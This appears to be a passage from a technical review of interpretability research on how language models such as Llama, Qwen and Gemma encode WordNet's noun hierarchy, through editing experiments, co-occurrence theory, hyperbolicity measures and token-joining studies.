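The number β sets the strength of the edit, and the length ‖h‖ keeps it in proportion to the hidden state. An edit counted as successful if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, an edit turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player when the target was tennis player. The table compares accuracy and edit success on pairs that all four models got right.

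| | Living things: parent read correctly | Living things: edit succeeds | Places: parent read correctly | Places: edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

For living things, the parent is easier to read in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, yet edits succeed less than a quarter as often. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information Qwen3 14B uses for its answer may not be in linear form. Directions from two simpler methods did no better on living things in this model, with success rates of 0.15 and 0.07, so the failure is not specific to their map. Another possibility is that the edit came at the wrong stage. The directions come from layer 25 of 40, by which point the model may already have passed the parent's identity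 to later tokens. In earlier layers, where a change could still have an effect, the same direction may not represent the same parent.

A map that Sakata and colleagues trained on one subject area could often identify parents in another, but edits made with it succeeded much less often, and for some combinations of areas almost never. A linear map can evidently pick up cues that correlate with a noun's class but that the model doesn't use to name that class.

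The successful edits show that the directions affect the output, but not at which layer. Sakata and colleagues made the same edit at every layer, so any one layer, or several together, could have produced the effect. Locating it would require editing one layer at a time and plotting the success rate against depth, much as *Amnesic Probing* did for part of speech in BERT. That curve could then be compared with a distance probe's results at each layer. If edits worked only in the first third of the network while the tree stayed readable to the end, the later layers would be carrying information that the model no longer used.

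Diera and Scherp also tested whether changing features of a hidden state changes the label their classifier gives. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of a large set, here 32,768. For each relation, they picked up to 296 features with the largest weights in the classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the hypernymy features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the classifier labelled as hypernymy, rather than one of the other three relations, by 69 percentage points. Removing them from hypernym pairs made the classifier drop the correct label in 35% of cases. The figures for GPT-2 were only 9 percentage points and 4%. Adding or removing equal numbers of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

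Diera and Scherp point out that all these effects are on the classifier, not on the words the model predicts. Since they chose the features by their weight in a linear classifier, changing them was bound to change its answers somewhat. The more informative finding is that adding hypernymy features worked better than removing them. Diera and Scherp take this to mean that the model stores hypernymy redundantly, so enough of it remains after they remove a few hundred features.

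Changing sparse features can also change a model's output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features that became active on the same tokens in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B. Some groups corresponded to a concept such as China, others to a relation such as "language of". When the researchers switched off the features for China and amplified those for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Swaps between ten countries succeeded in 96% of cases, and swaps between relations, such as from capital to currency, in 93%.

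Most concept groups began in the first layer, while relation groups were concentrated in later ones. This would fit a model that identifies the noun early and the relation being queried later, but a first-layer feature for China may reflect only the token "China", which the embedding already identifies, and need not contain information about what kind of thing China is. The groups also span many layers, so switching off a whole group does not locate the layers responsible for its effect any better than Sakata and colleagues' edits do.

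How far the method applies to word meaning is also uncertain. In the tasks closest to WordNet's relations, the model had to give synonyms or antonyms of eight verbs. Amplifying the features for "synonym" or "antonym" never made the model switch to that task, but the same method worked in 81% of cases when the target was the verb's first letter.

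## What word statistics predict, and the tree in the output vectors

A model's embedding and unembedding vectors already contain part of the WordNet tree, before any attention or feed-forward network has run. Nava and Wyart trace this to the fact that words close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in ordinary text. Their theory derives the arrangement of word vectors from that property alone, so it indicates how much of the tree a model could learn without a special mechanism for classifying nouns.

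### Co-occurrence and tree distance

Nava and Wyart counted how often nouns occur together in English Wikipedia. They deleted every word that WordNet does not list as a noun, then counted all pairs up to 16 positions apart, with more weight for closer pairs. Common words often occur together just by chance. To correct for this, they compared P_ij, the share of counted pairs made up of words i and j, with P_i P_j, the share expected if the two words were independent:

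M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ × (P_ij + P_i P_j))

M is 0 when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they occur together three times as often as that. It never exceeds 2.

The average of M fell steadily as tree distance grew from 0 to 6 links. The fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d)

where d is the tree distance. Each further link multiplies the value by 0.29, so f is 0.57 at one link, 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four. Pairs with these values occur together about 80%, 18% and 1% more often than chance. Co-occurrence thus separates a word's closest relatives from the rest of the vocabulary, but it barely distinguishes four links from six.

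The curve describes averages, and the theory does not model how individual pairs scatter around them. Nava and Wyart checked one alternative explanation, that words near each other in the tree co-occur only because their closest shared ancestor tends to be more specific. Among pairs whose closest shared ancestors were on the same level, M still fell with distance.

### How the splits arise

Word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate M. Nava and Wyart compute such vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, without training. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word, and multiplying M by this list of numbers scales every entry by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate of a word's vector, which is the word's number times the square root of the eigenvalue. The words therefore spread out most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

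In their main example, "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal". "Plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has "bird" and "fish". The vector with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for every other word is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1.80. Multiplying it by M gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". Every other word gets 0 because it is equally far from both. "Animal", for example, is one link from each, so it gets f(1) − f(1) = 0.

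For these seven words, the fitted curve gives the following leading eigenvectors:

| | organism | plant | flower | tree | animal | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
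| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.80 |

The broad split between plants and animals comes before the finer splits. Since the last two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and real data usually produce a mixture.

Two theorems extend this to larger trees in which every word has two children down to a common bottom level, provided that M depends only on tree distance. By the first theorem, we can choose the eigenvectors so that each one either gives all words on a level the same number, or contrasts the two branches below a single word and is 0 outside them. The second theorem orders them. If f is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which all words have the same sign. Among the contrasts, broader splits come first:

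λ(L) ≥ λ(L − 1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1)

Here λ(h) is the largest eigenvalue of a contrast below a word with h levels of descendants, and the root has L levels below it. In the example, λ(2) is 2.71 and λ(1) is 1.80. The order holds because we can build a pattern for a higher contrast by copying a lower one's and extending it to further levels, which can only raise the largest eigenvalue. The argument also works for three or more children per word, if that number is fixed. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the theorems apply to it only approximately.

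In this idealised case, distances between word vectors follow the order of the tree distances even without a probe. The squared distance between two words d links apart is 2 × (f(0) − f(d)), or 2.79, 3.60, 3.84 and 3.91 for one to four links, so the Spearman correlation with tree distance would be 1. However, the squared distance can never exceed 3.93, so the differences beyond two links are small and a little noise would scramble the order. A distance probe can counteract this by stretching the directions that separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, relative to the rest.

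### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and assigned each of them to one synset. From these they sampled trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root words, such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the leading directions of the real word vectors with those predicted by the fitted curve:

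g(k) = (1/k) × ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²

U_k holds the top k eigenvectors from the real vectors, and V_k holds the top k from the theory. The squared norm adds up the squares of all dot products between the two sets. g(k) is 1 if both sets span the same space, and averages k/15 for a random set. Eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can mix, so we compare whole spaces rather than individual eigenvectors.

The word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both matched the prediction better than they did after a random reassignment of vectors to words. They also matched it better than under a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors in each tree and only rearranged their positions. With trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and the match was better than under the stricter control for most of them, but not all.

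The word2vec vectors and the fitted curve come from the same Wikipedia counts, so the word2vec test is not fully independent. It mainly shows that individual trees follow the average pattern closely enough for the splits to appear. Gemma provides a better test because its vectors come from learning to predict the next token. But trees with the same root share many words, so 5,000 trees provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent ones would.

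Nava and Wyart's theory does not directly explain why Gemma's unembedding vectors fit its predictions, because Gemma's training does not factorise a table of co-occurrences. They regard extending the theory to transformer training as an open problem. *Learning to Read Out* describes a process that could produce a similar result. Each training step pulls the unembedding vector of the correct next token towards the current hidden state and pushes the vectors of other tokens away. Words that follow similar contexts, such as "dog" and "cat", are therefore likely to end up with similar vectors.

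### Right angles between parent and child

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had earlier explained the tree in unembedding vectors by what a model needs to do with it. Suppose that adding a vector ℓ_animal to the last hidden state makes animal words more likely. If the vector stands only for "animal", it should not favour mammals over birds. Because token scores are dot products with the unembedding vectors g, adding ℓ changes the gap between the scores of tokens y₁ and y₀ by

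ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

For ℓ_animal, this has to be 0 whenever both tokens are animals. All animal words must then have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable choice of lengths for the vectors, it follows that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector from a parent to its child is perpendicular to the parent's vector. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). Both children keep the first coordinate of "animal" and differ only in the second.

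Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun synsets, each with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary, including plurals and capitalised forms. They estimated a vector for each synset from the unembedding vectors of the words below it. Across the hierarchy, the step from parent to child was nearly at right angles to the parent's vector, with a cosine close to 0. Results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were similar.

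They also calculated how token scores change when the hidden state moves from "plant" towards "animal". The gap between animal and plant words changed by 5.1 on average, while the gap between reptiles and mammals changed by only −0.06. Individual reptile and mammal pairs did shift, with a standard deviation of 1.2, but the shifts nearly cancelled out.

The right angles depend on whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Without it, the cosines were not close to 0. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that whitening, combined with Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, would produce these right angles for almost any set of categories. Its plots for nonsense categories and for untrained unembedding vectors resemble those for animals.

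A small example shows why. Take six words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and declare the first three a category, with the first word alone as a subcategory. If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the dot product of the category with the step to the subcategory is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The words need not have anything in common. The right angle appears simply because the child's words are also among the parent's. (The post adds up the vectors instead of averaging them, in which case the result is −2 and the right angle disappears.)

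Park and colleagues had included a control for this problem. They estimated each synset's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so many of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. With shuffled vectors, the cosine dropped to about −0.2, which is roughly what averages of unrelated vectors would give, since a child with half of its parent's words would have a cosine of −0.24. With the original vectors, the cosine stayed close to 0. The post is therefore right that the plots alone are weak evidence, but whitening and high dimensionality cannot explain why the cosine stayed close to 0 in this control.

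Nava and Wyart agree that the pattern exists but dispute its cause. They constructed word vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied the same estimator to them, again with 70% samples. The cosines were close to 0 for true parents, though not exactly 0 even without noise, and far from 0 for randomly chosen parents. These vectors were never used to steer a model's output, so the functional argument cannot explain why they are nearly orthogonal. The vectors of words that are close in the tree share a component because the words co-occur, and that component remains whichever 70% of the words are sampled.

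This shows that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they produced it in Gemma. Nava and Wyart write that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which goes beyond their evidence. Testing the claim would require training models on text with altered co-occurrence to see whether the right angles change accordingly. The vectors' origin also does not settle whether a model uses them. The score changes that Park and colleagues calculated follow from the dot product, whatever produced the vectors.

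### When word categories appear during training

*Learning to Read Out* tracks the unembedding vectors of Pythia models through training. It uses 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, each with at least 20 single-token words. For each category, it trains a linear classifier on two-thirds of the unembedding vectors to separate members from non-members, then tests it on the remaining third. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

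In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. A category counted as readable once its accuracy stayed at 0.55 or higher and at least 0.05 above its starting value. This threshold is low, so accuracy still had much room to improve when a category reached it. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000 of 143,000, and 33 of them made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia 1B, the median category became readable at step 512.

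The categories reflect more than word frequency and length. By step 1,000, all 35 were easier to read than matched random sets of tokens and than labels shuffled among similar tokens. Keeping "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split lowered the final median only to 0.841. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compared the geometry of both input and output vectors with meaning, grammar and word frequency during training.

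The early date is compatible with Orhan and colleagues' finding that the WordNet distance score in Pythia 1B's hidden states kept rising gradually with training, because sorting words into 35 broad categories is much easier than ordering the distances between thousands of nouns. The unembedding vectors also can't be used to tell when the hidden states acquire a distinction. By step 512 of training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the last hidden state whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. That test concerns grammar, and *Learning to Read Out* has no equivalent test for WordNet categories.

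### What the layers could add

If the fixed vectors already carry the tree, it is not obvious why the distance scores that Orhan and colleagues measured should rise in the early layers. One reason is that the studies tested different words:

| | Words | Structure tested | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | single tokens | 593 noun synsets and their parents | unembedding |
| Nava and Wyart | 11,735 single-token nouns | trees of 15 words | mainly unembedding |
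| *Learning to Read Out* | single tokens | 35 broad categories | unembedding |
| Orhan and colleagues | 35,352 nouns, many with several tokens | distances across the whole noun graph | hidden states at every layer |

A noun with several tokens has no fixed vector of its own. Sakata and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' method therefore cannot represent "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. For such nouns, the layers have to combine the tokens before any vector for the whole noun can be near the right place in the tree. The early rise could come entirely from these nouns, with single-token nouns starting high and staying level.

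The single-token nouns are also an easier selection in other ways. They cover only about a seventh of WordNet's noun synsets, and a word can appear in the 15-word trees only if enough of its relatives are single tokens too. The words also remain ambiguous, because the data set assigns each word one synset but the word's unembedding vector still reflects every sense in which it occurs.

Gemma's unembedding vectors are not hidden states of any layer, so they cannot show how readable the tree is at each layer. Nava and Wyart also tested hidden states from one middle layer each of Gemma 2B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These hidden states matched the theory better than shuffled words did, but much less well than Gemma's unembedding vectors. One layer per model is not enough to tell where the tree becomes easier or harder to read.

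The Gemma comparison is still informative because this model also uses its output vectors as input vectors. The tree therefore appears to be more prominent in the vectors that enter the first layer than halfway through the network. Part of this drop could come from the use of capitalised inputs such as "Animal", which have different tokens from the lower-case forms and may split into several. The result does not contradict the rising distance scores, because those come from a trained linear map that can filter out unrelated information.

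Even for single-token nouns, the layers might create part of the tree or only make it easier to read. If a rare word's embedding does little more than identify the token, a feed-forward network could add the information that the word names a kind of dog. Or the embedding could already contain the class, and the layers could strengthen it relative to differences in spelling or frequency. Either process would raise the distance score.

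Researchers could start to distinguish them by training the same distance probe on the embeddings and on every layer, separately for single-token and multi-token nouns. If the probe's score for single-token nouns stays flat from the embeddings onwards, the layers make the tree no easier to read for these words. If the score rises, researchers could then remove from the embeddings every direction that helps a probe read the tree, and run the model on the edited vectors. If the tree becomes readable again a few layers later, it must come from knowledge in the layers' weights, which the model can look up as long as it can still identify the token. If the score stays low, the layers mostly pass on what the embeddings contain.

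The experiment would need a control that removes an equal number of random directions, to show how much damaging the inputs lowers the score by itself. It would also need to show that a non-linear probe fails on new words after the removal. If the probe succeeded, the layers might only be converting a non-linear form of the tree into a linear one. Pythia suits this experiment because its input and output vectors are separate, so researchers could edit the embeddings without changing the vectors that produce its predictions.

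## Tree-likeness of hidden states measured without WordNet

The studies discussed so far start from WordNet's tree and look for it in a model's vectors. Gromov hyperbolicity needs no reference tree. It measures how closely the distances within a set of points resemble distances in some tree. Across the layers of ten decoders, its profile is nearly the reverse of the probe profiles. The middle layers, where a linear probe reads the WordNet tree well, appear the least tree-like.

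### The four-point condition

There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. For each split, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other. In a tree, the two largest of these three sums are always equal. Dog, wolf, cat and oak give the following sums in the version of WordNet that keeps one parent per synset:

| Pairs | Sum of distances |
|---|---|
| dog–wolf and cat–oak | 2 + 13 = 15 |
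| dog–cat and wolf–oak | 4 + 13 = 17 |
| dog–oak and wolf–cat | 13 + 4 = 17 |

The link between canine and carnivore separates dog and wolf from the other two nouns. In each of the last two splits, both paths between paired nouns cross this link. Neither path in the first split does, so its sum is smaller by 2.

Gromov's delta measures how far four points depart from the rule:

δ = ½ × (largest sum − second-largest sum)

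For the four nouns, δ is 0. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2, while the diagonals add up to 2√2, or about 2.83. This makes δ 0.41, and no tree can reproduce the square's distances exactly. The δ of a larger set is the highest value among all its groups of four. Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* that a set of points fits some tree exactly if and only if its δ is 0.

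Doubling all distances doubles δ, so comparisons use relative δ, which is δ divided by the diameter, the largest distance in the set. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova et al., 2019) uses 2δ/diameter, which can range from 0 to 1. Other researchers leave out the factor of 2. The square has a diameter of √2, so its relative δ is 0.29 without the factor and 0.59 with it.

The square is also the worst case for ordinary straight-line distances. Quraishi (2026), in *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs*, proves that δ/diameter cannot exceed 0.293 in the plane. The same ceiling holds for vectors with any number of coordinates. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, a and c those in the second largest, and b and d those in the smallest. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds in every dimension, gives

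pq ≤ ac + bd ≤ (a + c)²/2

If p and q both equal the diameter D, then a + c is at least √2 × D, so δ is at most (2D − √2 × D)/2, or 0.293 D. A shorter p or q lowers this limit. Values of 2δ/diameter near 1 require another kind of distance, such as distance along the surface of a sphere.

### The profile across layers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured relative δ in four models with 1.5 billion parameters and six with 7 or 8 billion. Two are Llama models and the rest are versions of Qwen2.5, including one trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took 2,748 prompts from four benchmarks and measured each prompt at every layer of every model. The models have 298 layers in total, counting the embeddings, so this gave 818,904 measurements.

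Each measurement covers all the tokens of one prompt at one layer. The researchers drew 2,000 groups of four tokens, estimated δ from the Euclidean distances between their hidden states and divided it by the largest distance. A prompt of 100 tokens contains about 3.9 million such groups, so the sample is small. The medians for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model show the typical profile:

| Benchmark | Embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
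|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

The values stay nearly level across the middle layers (relative depth 0.35 to 0.70), with little difference between benchmarks, then fall sharply near the output. For every combination of model and benchmark, the final layer was lower than the middle layers by about 0.3 to 0.5. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent word identity, grammar and context all at once, which no single tree can fit, and that the final layers compress this information towards the next-token prediction, but they say their measurements do not establish the mechanism.

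### Size and model family

The table gives final-layer medians for the models in the comparisons of size and family.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.526 | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.549 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.624 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.476 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.471 |
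| Qwen2.5 7B Coder Instruct | 0.474 | 0.438 | 0.484 | 0.472 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.422 | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.418 | 0.448 | 0.445 | 0.405 |

Model size has a weak and irregular effect. With all benchmarks pooled, the larger base model is 0.029 lower than the smaller one, while the larger mathematics model is 0.035 higher. These are only two pairs of models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. Both sizes have 28 layers, so the comparison cannot show whether depth changes where the plateau starts or ends.

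Models of about the same size differ much more. Qwen2.5 Math 7B has the highest pooled median, at 0.633, and Llama 3 8B Instruct the lowest, at 0.429. Model family explains only part of this difference, because the coding version of Qwen2.5 is closer to the Llama models than to its own base model. On code, it scores 0.438, while the base model scores 0.676. Specialisation does not always lower the values, since the mathematics version is less tree-like than the base model even on mathematics.

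### Values above the ceiling

Yang, Hu and colleagues define relative δ as δ/diameter and use Euclidean distances, so no value should exceed 0.293, but every median in the two tables does. Using 2δ/diameter instead would raise the limit only to 0.586, far below the 0.996 reported for the middle layers. The actual calculation must therefore differ from the published formula, and the paper does not explain how.

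*Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by a different team, reported values within the ceiling. It computed 2δ/diameter for each arithmetic prompt given to Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two LLaMA models. The averages were 0.06 to 0.12 for the embeddings and 0.23 to 0.34 for the last hidden states. The embeddings were more tree-like than the last layer in every case, whereas the atlas finds the opposite for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on three of four benchmarks. The earlier study did not measure the layers in between.

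The plateau may also have little to do with how most tokens are arranged. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies "massive activations", extreme values in a few coordinates of the hidden states, in models including Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. Layers near the input create these values and layers near the output cancel them, so they persist across roughly the same layers as the plateau. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) links the first token's very long vector to the compression of middle-layer representations in six models.

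By the published formula, one token very far from the others should bring relative δ close to 0. Suppose the ordinary tokens are at most 1 apart and the first token is about 1,000 from all of them. By the triangle inequality, δ is then at most 1, so relative δ is at most about 0.001. Yet the atlas reports values near 1 for these layers. If the first token causes the plateau, its height doesn't measure how tree-like the other tokens are, and the middle layers may not be the least tree-like. Recomputing the profile without the first token would show how much that token affects it.

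The choice of distance could matter too. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* compares whole prompts and finds that Euclidean distances mainly reflect how vectors lengthen with depth. Differences in topic become visible only with a cosine distance on centred vectors. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried other distances on code generated by the base and coding versions of Qwen2.5, and the coding version remained more tree-like. This supports the difference between the two models at the final layer but does not test the plateau.

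### Why the two profiles can both be right

Even if the middle layers are the least tree-like, a probe can still read the WordNet tree there. Delta uses every coordinate of the hidden states, while a probe can ignore most of them. As an invented example, let the first coordinate distinguish animals from plants and the second singular from plural:

| | Class | Number |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
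| dogs | 0 | 1 |
| oak | 1 | 0 |
| oaks | 1 | 1 |

The four words form a square, so relative δ is as high as Euclidean distances allow. A probe that keeps only the first coordinate puts "dog" and "dogs" at one point and "oak" and "oaks" at another. The three sums are then 0, 2 and 2, and δ is 0. Real hidden states combine many more properties that can vary separately, and each combination can form a square like this one. This fits Orhan and colleagues' plot of Llama 2 13B, which followed the WordNet tree only after the probe mapped the hidden states.

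The points being measured also differ. A prompt includes articles, punctuation and digits, which are not part of the noun tree, and its few nouns usually contribute little to δ. Orhan and colleagues instead used isolated nouns from all of WordNet.

A low δ does not necessarily mean that the points follow WordNet's tree, because δ does not depend on which word each vector belongs to. Shuffling the nouns among their vectors would leave δ unchanged, but a probe could no longer place new nouns. The tokens of a prompt could be tree-like because of their grammar, topic or position. *StructLens* (2026) builds a tree at each layer by linking every token to a similar earlier one, without using WordNet. Such a tree exists for any set of vectors, so building one does not show that δ is low.

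Points can have a low δ without any hierarchy. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (Gilbert and Yim, 2024) examines random points in many dimensions as an example of data that can look tree-like. If each of 4,096 coordinates is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, two points are typically about 90 apart, give or take 1. All three sums are then almost equal, so δ is close to 0. The points nearly fit a star, a tree in which branches of equal length connect every point to the centre.

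Differences in word frequency can also look like a hierarchy in embeddings. Yang, B B and colleagues (2024) found in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that the average vector length in Llama 3 8B rises from 0.35 for function words such as "to" to 0.50 for general nouns such as "animal" and 0.57 for a group of specific words such as "dog". They interpret this as a sign of hierarchy, but the words become rarer in the same order.

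A low δ alone does not guarantee that a tree fits the distances closely, because the maximum error also depends on the number of points. A theorem that Houedry and colleagues cite guarantees, for n points, a tree whose distances are off by at most 2δ × log₂(n − 2). For 100 tokens with a diameter of 1 and a δ of 0.04, similar to the embeddings in the 2024 study, this allows an error of up to 0.53, though the actual fit may be much better.

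### A test on the same nouns and layers

To test this explanation, researchers could compute δ and train a distance probe on the same nouns at every layer of one model. Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B would allow a comparison with the atlas. Each noun should follow a fixed start token, so that the noun itself does not become the first token and take on its extreme values. At each layer, the researchers would then measure three things on nouns held out of the probe's training:

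- the relative δ of the full hidden states
- their relative δ after the probe's mapping
- the Spearman correlation between the mapped distances and tree distances.

The probe fits squared distances to tree distances, so both δ measurements should use squared distances. For four nouns in a chain, each one link from the next, a perfect probe gives squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, and δ is 0. Taking square roots first would give a δ of 0.05 despite the perfect fit.

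If the explanation is right, the full hidden states in the middle layers will have a high δ, the mapped states will have a low δ, and the correlation will be high. If the mapping does not lower δ, the probe may be recovering little more than the rough order of distances between broad classes. If the full states already have a low δ when only nouns are included, the plateau in the atlas probably comes from the other tokens in its prompts or from its method of calculating δ.

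The test needs two controls. A random map to the same number of dimensions would show how much of any change in δ comes from dropping coordinates. A probe trained on shuffled nouns would show whether fitting any tree makes the mapped distances of new nouns more tree-like. The researchers should also report the average δ over groups of four, since a single unusual group can determine the maximum. *Fitting trees to ℓ₁-hyperbolic distances* (2024) gives the example of a tree with one added loop, which has the same maximum δ as the loop alone.

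The researchers could also apply neighbour joining, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining neighbouring points, to the full hidden states of the late layers and compare the result with WordNet. If δ falls towards the output but the fitted tree gets no closer to WordNet's, the late layers are becoming tree-like in a way that has little to do with hypernyms.

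## How a word's form and sense change from layer to layer

The WordNet score could rise and fall across layers as a side effect of other changes in the hidden state. In the early layers, a model has to combine the tokens of a word and use context to select one of the word's senses. Near the output, a decoder has to predict the next token. Researchers have tracked each of these processes through the layers without using the hypernym tree, and their results help explain why the WordNet score rises and falls where it does.

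### Joining the tokens of a word

A decoder may receive "unhappiness" as the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how it turns them into one word. They first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens between 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. At each layer, a classifier compared the last token's hidden state with its four nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and dropped slightly after layer 20. With the second-to-last token, it reached only 61%, so the model seems to recognise the complete word and not just a familiar run of tokens.

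They then checked whether the word could also be identified from the hidden state. They split single-token words into pieces (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and looked for the token embedding closest to the hidden state of the last piece. The share of words for which this was the original word's embedding began to rise after layer 4, passed 80% around layer 15 and then declined.

Words that normally span several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt and had the model repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, it failed at every layer. Success peaked about ten layers earlier than in the first test, perhaps because the model can use a vector that does not yet closely match any embedding.

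Attention and the feed-forward networks contribute at different stages. In two-token words, the last token's attention to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. From around layer 3 or 4, some feed-forward networks added a vector that matched the whole word. These additions occurred in about 5% of layers. When the researchers deleted them, the share of split words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random additions had almost no effect.

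The deletion also made Llama 2 7B worse at naming capitals. The model named the right capital for 88% of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. This fell to 41% when they deleted the additions that matched the country's name, and to 74% when they deleted random ones. The early layers therefore collect a word's tokens and also look up the word in the model's weights, which could bring in information about its class.

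In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token, the three tokens before it and the next one. The current and previous tokens became much harder to identify within the first layers when the current token was the last in a multi-token word or name. The hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, soon contained little readable trace of either "Star" or "Wars". Other tokens did not show this sudden drop in probe accuracy.

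Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model has replaced the tokens with a representation of the whole unit. But the drop is not a reliable marker of single words. When they used it to search Wikipedia text for units, they found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words with Llama 2 7B, and even fewer with Llama 3 8B. Many of the units found with Llama 3 8B were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists".

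Llama 2 7B joins the tokens of most words by layers 5 to 7, which fits well with the WordNet score of Llama 2 13B reaching 80% of its maximum by layer 6. Kaplan and colleagues found similar trends, with slightly lower success, when they left out the preceding text, so the process should also apply to the isolated nouns in the WordNet test. If the model erases the separate tokens in these layers, the token shared by nouns such as "sea bass" and "sea trout" cannot explain why the score rises there. Nouns whose tokens a model never joins could lower its score, particularly in small models that have learned fewer words.

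But joining tokens cannot raise the score of single-token nouns. *I have been poking around with LLMs*, a LessWrong post, gave the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict properties such as whether the object is edible. The classifiers were most accurate at layers 2 to 7. Common nouns like "apple" need little or no joining, so this suggests that the early layers also make the properties of familiar words easier to read.

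### Selecting a sense

Some studies of word meaning by layer use one vector per word, whatever its sense, while others test whether the hidden state reflects the word's sense in a particular sentence. Vulić and colleagues took the first approach with BERT-style encoders in 2020 and found most of the information about word meaning in the lower layers.

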